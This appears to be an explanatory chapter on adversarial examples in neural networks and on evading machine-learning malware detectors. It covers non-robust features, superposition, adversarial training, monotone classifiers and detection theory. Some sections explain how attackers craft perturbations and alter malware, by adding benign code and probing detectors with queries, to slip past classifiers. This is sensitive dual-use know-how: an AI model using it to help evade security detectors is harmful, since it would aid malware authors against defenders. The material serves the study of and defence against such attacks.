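If an attacker can change each input by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget), they raise the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. This raises the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger.

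Suppose the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image are all +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 0.5. If each color value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value can shift the score by only 0.0003. Changing all of them can shift it by 0.96, which is enough to lower it to −0.46 and change its sign.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves by 0.031 up or down at random, the score typically shifts by 0.017. The coordinated change shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much. For a photograph with 224 × 224 pixels and three colors, the factor is about 388. A network can therefore be highly accurate on images with random noise and still misclassify every image that an attacker has altered by the same amount.

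*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A deep network has no single list of weights w, so the attack instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. In the paper's test, one step along the signs of this gradient made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks such as **projected gradient descent** (PGD) take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

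*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that the network is linear in the region around an input. It found that an image and its adversarial version usually lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results rule out the strict version of the explanation, but they don't refute the simpler point that many small changes can add up, since a gradient can be a good guide even where the function isn't linear.

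The arithmetic shows that a network with weight on thousands of tiny variations is vulnerable, but it doesn't explain why training would put weight on them.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny variations are informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and code the label y as +1 or −1.

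- A feature is **useful** if E[y f(x)] is positive, so that it correlates with the label.
- It is **robustly useful** if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input, that is, if E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.
- A **non-robust feature** is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If the worst permitted change lowers y f(x) by 0.1 on average for the first feature and by 0.8 for the second, their correlations under attack are 0.4 and −0.3. The second feature then tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training treats both features as equally useful because its loss depends only on unaltered inputs.

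A non-robust feature resembles a shortcut feature in that an attacker can change either one without changing the correct label. But many shortcuts can't be changed by small edits to the input. For example, turning the water behind a bird into land takes far more than 8 steps per color value.

To test whether networks learn useful features that people don't notice, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They picked a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. An altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

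In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of an image didn't help predict its label. In the other, they gave every image from one class the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible content then did predict the label in training, but a network that relied on it would be wrong on the test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
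|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The altered images must therefore have contained information about their new classes that also holds for real photographs.

The researchers also tried the reverse. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same final-layer representation in a network trained to resist attacks. They started from unrelated images so that features the robust network ignored would no longer match the label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the resulting network had good normal accuracy but almost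 no robustness. This suggests that the vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method.

The account also explains the **transfer** of attacks, where a perturbation made for one network fools another. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so altering those features should affect all the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

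One objection is that the relabelled images may contain faint traces of visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random labels. The result with one new label per class is harder to explain this way, because the strongest visible features in those images would lead the network to the wrong answer.

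Some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

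Critics also question what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the features were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, they would be fragile because they depend on a small part of the image, not because they are meaningless patterns peculiar to a dataset.

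### Interference between overlapping features

The other main account is based on how the network stores its features rather than which patterns the data contain. In **superposition**, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This is common in the last layer of large networks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 activations.

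The cost of overlap follows from the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a representation h as the sum of its features' directions vᵢ multiplied by their strengths aᵢ. If every direction has length 1, a readout for feature j computes

vⱼ · h = vⱼ · (Σ aᵢvᵢ) = aⱼ(vⱼ · vⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The reading is the feature's own strength plus **interference**, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

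Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker can change the strength of every feature independently by at most 0.1. Changing feature j moves its reading by at most 0.1, but changing the other 100 can move it by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, ten times as much. If the 100 changes had random signs, their combined effect would typically be only about 0.1. If all the feature directions were at right angles, the 100 changes would have no effect on the reading of feature j.

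Ordinary inputs rarely cause this problem because most features are absent from any one input. If feature j is absent and three of the others are present at strength 1, the reading is 0.3, and a readout that ignores anything below 0.5 correctly treats j as absent. The attack above can raise the reading by 1.1 to 1.4, so the readout registers a feature that is barely present. False readings in one layer then become inputs to the next, where the same error can occur.

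This is the same kind of sum as in the linear score, but it explains why the network is sensitive to many unrelated changes. The network's features have to overlap to fit into the available dimensions.

### A task in which the features are known

Testing the superposition account on photographs is difficult because nobody knows the full list of features in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues therefore designed an artificial task. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest total. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so they don't need to keep perturbations small and assume the answer hasn't changed.

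Their network first compresses the input into m numbers and then computes a score for each of k classes. When m is smaller than k, the network has to use superposition. The most effective change to input i, for an attack that turns class s into class t, is then

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the representation, and w_t and w_s are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. In this network, the inputs for a class move the representation in roughly the same direction the network uses to read out that class.

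For example, in two dimensions, class 1 might have the direction (1, 0) and class 2 the direction (0, 1). An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41 and the attack lowers its inputs, although class 3 is neither the starting class nor the target. This is why a successful perturbation can look like noise to someone who doesn't know the directions.

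Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare these predicted perturbations with the ones PGD found. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity to prediction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The close match is not very surprising, because PGD follows gradients and, in this linear network, the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores. Attacks that don't calculate gradients are a harder test, and they matched less well. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes had a similarity of 0.79 to the prediction, and one that searches using only the scores had 0.55.

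Better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight. Adding classes also narrows the margins between them, which may account for some of that decline, but it can't explain why every attack failed when there was no superposition.

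The same task provides an explanation for transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are equal and so are the best perturbations. Whether networks arrive at the same arrangement depends on the training data, because training tends to reduce interference between features that often occur together. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points and tried each network's adversarial examples on others:

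| Features in the training data | Successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Occur independently | 5% |
| Occur in pairs | 33% |
| Occur in a pattern that links all classes | 98% |

When features are independent, a network can arrange their directions in many ways, so an attack on one network usually fails on another. But the pattern that links all classes allows almost no variation in how the directions are arranged.

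The researchers then tested image networks with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict which classes' scores would rise or fall, excluding the starting and target classes, whose scores must change for the attack to work. On CIFAR-10, the predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, and at 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

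The networks with the best match were not good classifiers. The two-dimensional network had an accuracy of 58.7% on unaltered inputs, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network. But a network may use few dimensions even when many are available. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the number of dimensions that carried most of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

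Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The artificial task supports the claim that it is sufficient, since superposition alone made the network vulnerable. The task cannot show how much of an ordinary image network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct the original features. These models pack more features into each unit when most features are absent from each input, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred.

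In one experiment, researchers trained 30 models, with features present in 10% to 100% of inputs, and attacked each model with perturbations one tenth the length of the input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect. When they trained the toy models partly on adversarial examples, the models became more robust and represented fewer features per unit. In the models they compared in detail, this training cut average interference by about half. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

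The researchers also studied a real network, ResNet18, using versions that others had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so the researchers trained **sparse autoencoders** on its activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, and its error should be higher when many features overlap. The error was consistently lower for the more robust versions.

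This evidence is indirect for two reasons. The autoencoder's error is only a proxy for superposition, and some other difference between the networks might make their activations easier to reconstruct. The experiment also changed robustness and measured the proxy. Testing whether superposition causes vulnerability requires changing superposition and measuring robustness, which Gorton and Lewis did only in the toy models.

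In another test on ResNet18, PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would produce such an increase, but so would an attack that altered many non-robust features.

### Where the two accounts meet

Both accounts predict transfer and noise-like perturbations, so neither observation can decide between them. They differ more clearly on what would make a network robust:

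| | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | Fragile patterns in the data | Overlapping directions in the network |
| What should reduce it | Removing those patterns from the training data | Placing features at right angles |
| Condition for transfer | Networks learn the same fragile features | Networks arrange their features in the same way |
| Strongest evidence | Training on relabelled photographs | Artificial tasks with a controlled number of dimensions |

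A network can be vulnerable because one of its features is fragile, even if its features don't interfere with each other. Suppose a network stores an animal's shape and a faint texture at right angles, so that they don't interfere, and adds their strengths to get a score. For a certain image, both have strength 1 and the score is 2. If the permitted change to the image can lower the shape by 0.1 and the texture by 3, the score can fall to −1.1, and the attack succeeds because the texture is so easy to change.

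In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, by contrast, every input is genuine evidence for its class. Networks trained on the same data are vulnerable when they have too few dimensions and resistant when they have enough. In the researchers' view, whether a feature is robust depends on whether the network stores it in a direction that interferes with the decision.

The accounts are compatible in most real cases. A network that uses thousands of faint patterns has more features to store, which increases superposition. Ilyas and colleagues' account would then explain Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, because a network that no longer uses fragile patterns has fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on relabelled images works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. No experiment has yet measured how much each mechanism contributes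 in a large network trained on ordinary data.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is **adversarial training**, which trains the network on the worst permitted version of each input. It replaces the ordinary loss with

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is an attack, a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights θ. The outer minimization is gradient descent on the altered inputs with their original, correct labels. The two steps alternate throughout training, so the attacks change as the network does.

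The effect on features is easiest to see in a linear score. Let cᵢ = E[y xᵢ] be the correlation between input i and the label. Without an attack, the average of y(w · x), which measures how far scores fall on the correct side of zero, is Σ wᵢcᵢ. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation reduces it to

Σ (wᵢcᵢ − ε|wᵢ|)

In adversarial training, a positive weight on input i helps only if cᵢ is greater than ε, because an attacker can otherwise cancel the correlation within the budget. In ordinary training, any positive correlation is enough for the weight to help.

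Relying only on features that an attacker can't reverse can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose one feature of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 1,000 features each average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Each of these predicts the class only slightly better than chance, but their sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can reverse all 1,000 averages, which reduces the accuracy of the sum to about 0.1%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, so a rule based on it stays 95% accurate under attack, but on unaltered inputs it is 4.9 points less accurate than the sum.

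Robustness does not require giving up accuracy on every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe one for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. The superposition account suggests that robustness can also lower accuracy because reducing the overlap between features leaves the network room for fewer of them.

Adversarial training also needs an attack that comes close to maximizing the loss within the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained against a fast one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Better one-step methods reached 42.43% robust accuracy. At half the budget, the simple method reached 61.58%, so its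 success against small perturbations did not carry over to larger ones.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss in ordinary accuracy for 186 networks on RobustBench by comparing them with networks trained without attacks. The last column of this table uses only the 90 networks that could be compared with one of exactly the same architecture.

| Images and budget | Average loss against the best ordinary network | Average loss against the same architecture |
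|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The same-architecture column is the better estimate of what adversarial training costs, although the accuracies come from different publications with different training methods.

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 was 73.71%, from a 2024 network with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. An early adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leading network's ordinary accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the undefended network at the start of this section, but reaching it took a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic training images. Small networks score lower. For example,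 *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a 2025 method with an ordinary accuracy of 82.27% and a robust accuracy of 50.75%. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored 62.12% under attack and 78.80% without.

Such scores are upper limits, because they count only the errors that known attacks can find. Another 2024 network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. A stronger attack also reduced a third network's score from 71.28% to 64.20%.

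More data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises earlier work that found a plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10. This is partly because some perturbations within the budget also fool people, so the original label may no longer be right. Stevinson and colleagues also note that the gains from adversarial training are largely specific to the type of attack used in training. A network trained against small pixel changes may still be fooled by a rotation or a shift in color. Such training offers even less assurance against changes to a program, where the limit is that the program must still run.

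## How a detector fares when the opponent responds to it

When a malware author changes compilers because a detector flagged the old files, the size and direction of the resulting shift in the files depend on the detector's weaknesses. A software company's files also change when it switches compilers, but for reasons unrelated to any malware detector.

Suppose a malicious program has 1,000 working variants and a detector misses five of them. If the variants spread at random, the detector misses 0.5% of the copies. An **adaptive opponent**, someone who chooses inputs in response to the detector, sends only copies of one of those five, and the detector misses them all. The harmless files stay the same, so the false-positive rate doesn't change. An operator who watches only the alarms sees fewer of them and may conclude that attacks have declined.

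This can be written as a game. The defender moves first and fixes a score f and a threshold τ. The opponent has a harmful input z and can afford to make a set A(z) of inputs that do the same harm. From these they choose the one with the lowest score:

z* = argmin over z′ in A(z) of f(z′)

The attack gets through if f(z*) is below τ. An ordinary test measures how often f(z) reaches τ, while protection against this opponent depends on how often f(z*) does. The second rate can't be higher than the first, because the opponent can always leave z unchanged. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe malware detection as a game of this kind. They aim to raise the opponent's costs until attacks stop being profitable, a more modest goal than stopping every attack.

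The opponent's success also depends on what they know and how many **queries** they can make, where a query means submitting an input and seeing the result. An opponent who sees only whether an alarm went off, and tries the 1,000 variants in random order, needs about 170 tries on average and has about a 5% chance of succeeding within ten. An opponent who also sees the score can tell whether a change brought the input closer to evading detection, even when the alarm still goes off. An opponent with a copy of the detector can make as many queries as they like. According to Microsoft, malware authors have traditionally tested new versions offline against antivirus products until one got through, and criminal services sell help with this.

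### Changing numbers and changing programs

Someone attacking an image classifier can set each pixel directly, but someone attacking a malware detector has to change a program, from which the detector then computes its numbers. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call the set of real objects, such as programs or messages, the **problem space**, and the set of number lists computed from them the **feature space**. Many programs can have the same list, and some lists belong to no program. For example, no program can import zero system functions and also import the one for deleting files.

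Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions that a problem-space attack has to meet:

- **Available transformations.** The opponent must be able to make the change, for instance by adding code when they can't safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did.
- **Plausibility.** The result must look like a normal program to a person who inspects it.
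- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning step before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions often changes features that the opponent didn't mean to change, which the paper calls **side-effect features**. Suppose adding a certain function call lowers the score by 2, but the call needs a library that raises the score by 0.5. The score then falls by 1.5 in most programs, and by 2 in a program that already includes the library. An opponent usually can't calculate all such effects in advance, so they have to search.

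An attack in problem space can therefore succeed only if an attack in feature space succeeds within the permitted changes. A defender who could prove that no such feature-space attack exists would be safe from problem-space attacks too. But finding one doesn't show that a working program can carry it out, unless the opponent can turn every permitted change in the feature values into a change in the program.

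In practice, these conditions were not much of an obstacle. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless apps to malicious ones to evade a linear detector of Android malware and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features. Except for apps on which their tool crashed, they could alter every detected malicious app to evade either detector, in most cases in under 100 seconds. The hardened detector forced them to change more features, but this made little difference to the size and other overall statistics of the resulting apps, so the number of changed features had overstated how hard the detector was to evade.

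### The cost of changing a feature

A better measure is the **difficulty of changing a feature**, which is the least money, time or function the opponent must give up to move the feature to a given value while the attack still works. A feature is **incidental** to an attack if it is easy to change, and **necessary** if removing it would defeat the attack's purpose. Most features fall in between.

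Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A hypothetical ransomware detector raises an alarm at a score of 2 or more.

| | Encrypts many files | Contacts a known criminal server | Contains common library code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +3 | +3 | −2 | |
| Old ransomware | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Altered ransomware | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Backup program | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

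The attacker can easily move to a new server and include library code, and together these changes bring the score below the threshold. The ransomware must still use encryption. But it now has the same representation as a backup program, so no readout of these three features can tell them apart.

Perturbation budgets for images usually treat all input features alike. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* argues that this is unrealistic for malware and other data whose features depend on one another, and lets features change by different amounts during adversarial training. But how hard a feature is to change can also depend on the direction of the change. Incer and colleagues point out that anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, while getting malware signed by a trusted authority is difficult.

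Malware can carry a trusted signature, even though one is difficult to obtain. Microsoft lists several malware families that did, in many cases because criminals had impersonated registered businesses to get the signatures. Any estimate of how difficult something is for opponents depends on what they can do at a particular time, and it can be wrong.

### Why past accuracy overstates protection

The case against trusting a detector's test results rests on three premises:

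1. Training selects features that predict the label in past data.
2. Some of these features are cheap to change without losing the harm.
3. Opponents can find changes that work.

If all three are true, and an opponent can bring scores below the threshold by changing only the features that are easy to change, then a detector's accuracy on past attacks overstates its protection against opponents who respond to it.

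The best supported of the three claims is that training selects predictive features. The training loss has no term for how easily an attacker could change a feature, so the criminal server in the example can get the same weight as the encryption. Malware authors can easily change some features, such as network addresses and header information. Incer and colleagues dropped both when they examined 13 categories of features from an earlier malware detector and kept only eight.

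The argument doesn't establish how large the overstatement is. A criminal whose targets don't use the detector has no reason to respond to it, and for one who does respond, the easy changes may not be enough to evade it. Each of the usual defences is meant to make one of the premises false or to limit the damage when all of them are true.

### Secrecy

Opponents should find a detector harder to evade if they don't know which features it uses. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much harder in *More Is Never Less*. They trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 and attacked them from July 2022 to December 2024. Each attack could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The figures below are the average share of previously detected malware that escaped detection after the attack, across all the detectors without built-in protection against additions.

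| What the opponent knows | Malware that escaped |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 62.3% |
| Verdicts and the type of features | 82.8% |
| Scores as well (two search methods) | 61.3% and 89.5% |
| The whole model | 96.4% |

Secrecy helped, but an opponent who added code at random still succeeded more than half the time. This opponent saw the detector's verdict after every addition, so the experiment is weak evidence about an opponent who gets no feedback. The researchers also calculated how the additions would change the features instead of building and running every altered app. They allowed up to 100 additions, a deliberately large number.

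Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that the opponent has full knowledge of the detector, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. This is a cautious assumption for a test and doesn't describe the typical criminal. A defender can limit the feedback opponents get without hiding the design. For example, Microsoft runs many of its models on its own servers, so opponents must either attack without testing first or test where the company can watch them.

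### Costly features and monotone classifiers

Another approach is to use only features that are hard to change. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz conclude that this rules out too many features for Windows programs, since an opponent can change almost every feature at least partly by adding useless content to a file. However, many features are hard to change in only one direction. A malware author can easily import an extra system function but can't easily remove one that the program uses.

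**Monotone classifiers** exploit this difference. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If raising a feature never lowers the classifier's score, an opponent who can only raise features can't lower the score, however many changes they make and however well they know the classifier. For a feature that is easy to remove but hard to add, such as a signature, the designer reverses the direction, so that removing it can't lower the score. The designer has to drop features that are easy to change both ways.

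The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. Gimenez and colleagues warn against features based on proportions, which an opponent can change by adding bytes to a file. For example, if 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value, adding 1,000 other bytes lowers their share from 10% to 5%, but the count stays at 100. Combining features can also help. A program can load a function when it starts or later while it runs, and malware authors can easily switch between the two. Incer and colleagues therefore merged the features for these two methods into one that records whether the program imports the function at all.

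Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The proof builds those features from the order in which the detector ranks programs, so it shows that they exist but not how to find them. Their practical method learns a transformation from examples of attacks, and its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in those examples.

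### The price of monotonicity

In the ransomware example, a monotone classifier can't use the server address, which the attacker can easily add or remove, and it can't lower a program's score for containing common library code. That leaves only encryption, which the ransomware and the backup program share, so the classifier must flag both or neither.

Incer and colleagues measured this loss in detection on more than a million programs. Their monotone classifier caught 62% of later malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted one. They call this drop the "cost of security". The guarantee also applies only to malware that the classifier already detects. The other 38% got past it without any changes, and an opponent who can write a new program instead of altering an old one may produce one that also gets past.

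Herzog and colleagues tried to lower the price with a detector called MalSets. An app is treated as a set S of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A network φ turns each string s into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position:

r_j(S) = max over s in S of φ_j(s)

Adding strings can only raise these maxima. Suppose an app has r = (0.9, 0.1) and an added string has the values (0.2, 0.7). The new maxima are (0.9, 0.7). With readout weights of 2 and −3, the score still falls from 1.5 to −0.3, so the maxima alone don't protect the detector. With weights of 2 and 0.5, it rises from 1.85 to 2.15. MalSets allows only positive weights in the readout but leaves φ unrestricted. (MalConv, the detector from the first section, also keeps maxima, but its readout can have negative weights.)

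No attack evaded any of the monotone detectors in the experiment, as the proof requires. The table compares detectors with and without the monotonicity constraint when nobody attacks them. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and a perfect score is 100.

| Type of detector | F1 without constraint | F1 with constraint | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
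| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets loses the least performance, partly because it can process strings that didn't exist when it was trained, whereas the others use a fixed list of 10,000 features. All the results come from one collection of Android apps. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who removes malicious features or corrupts the training data.

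The principle also works for detectors that monitor running programs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of a program's behaviour, where each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it. A program then can't hide a suspicious action by following it with many harmless ones.

### Several detectors

A defender can use monotone and unrestricted detectors together. Microsoft added its first monotone models to its antivirus in late 2018 and runs them alongside unrestricted ones. The monotone models detect less malware overall, but the company reported that one of them blocked malware its other models had missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

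Combining detectors can help less when the opponent adapts to them. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But an adaptive opponent searches for an input that gets a low score from every detector. If the detectors rely on the same superficial features, as networks trained on similar data often do, one change can fool all three. Combining detectors also increases false alarms, since three independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files together flag about 3%.

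Combining detectors helps most when evading one makes it harder to evade another. Adding harmless code lowers an ordinary detector's score but can't lower a monotone detector's. To evade both, an attacker must also remove malicious features, which usually takes more work.

### Fast response

A defender can also accept that some attacks will get through and retrain quickly. The opponent's advantage then lasts only until the next update.

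Herzog and colleagues tested retraining against a full-knowledge opponent that altered every malicious app. Each detector received labels for 400 apps a month and retrained on them. The opponent still evaded the basic linear detector every time. Its success rate against a recent detector based on reinforcement learning was 26%, down from 100% when altered apps never entered the training data. For the version of MalSets without the monotone readout, the rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%.

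Without attacks, the unrestricted version of MalSets had an F1 of 48.1 and the monotone version 38.4. When the opponent altered every malicious app and the detectors retrained monthly, the unrestricted version dropped to 36.7 and the monotone one stayed at 38.4. If the opponent also kept altering apps until the detector was confident enough not to send them to an analyst, the unrestricted version dropped to 30.3. The monotone version therefore scores higher only if a large share of malware authors adapt, and the experiments did not measure that share in real use.

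Retraining can also increase false positives, which are especially harmful when attacks are rare. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on altered files increased them drastically. Retraining also depends on someone noticing the attack and labelling it correctly, but successful attacks raise no alarm. And a monthly update is slow compared with an alteration that takes under two minutes.

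### Detecting the alteration itself

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that recognising and rejecting altered inputs is, in one important sense, no easier than classifying them correctly. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every altered input within ε of it, either gives the right class or refuses.

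Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at distance ε/2. The classifier returns the detector's answer unless the detector rejects the altered input. In that case, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that input.

Suppose inputs lie on a number line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 10 and ε = 4. The detector labels inputs between −1 and 1 "cat" and inputs between 9 and 11 "dog", and rejects all others. If an opponent moves the cat to 2, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches all inputs within 2 of the altered one, from 0 to 4, and finds accepted inputs between 0 and 1, all labelled "cat". The search always finds an accepted input because the original is within 2 of the altered one. Any label it finds is correct because every input searched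 is within 4 of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

The distance is halved because the alteration accounts for one half and the search for the other. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

However, the search can take an infeasible amount of computation when the detector is a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. It also doesn't rule out that detection is easier in practice. It is mainly useful for checking surprising claims, because the conversion needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier with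 90% at 4/255, but the best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, had about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

The theorem also requires a distance that is the same in both directions. Altering a program often takes more effort in one direction than the other, since adding a feature can be easy and removing it hard. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to monotone classifiers, which rely on this difference in effort.

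### Anomaly detection

A detector that learns only what normal activity looks like doesn't depend on past attacks. It flags whatever deviates from the norm, so it should be able to catch new attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that security teams rarely used such detectors to find network intrusions, despite years of research, because finding attacks is "fundamentally different" from the tasks where machine learning succeeds.

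The difficulties that Sommer and Paxson list include the serious consequences of errors, the wide variety of normal traffic, and the "semantic gap" between an unusual event and a harmful one. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours may do nothing unusual. The opponent responds by choosing the attack that looks most normal, and more attacks look normal when normal traffic is more varied.

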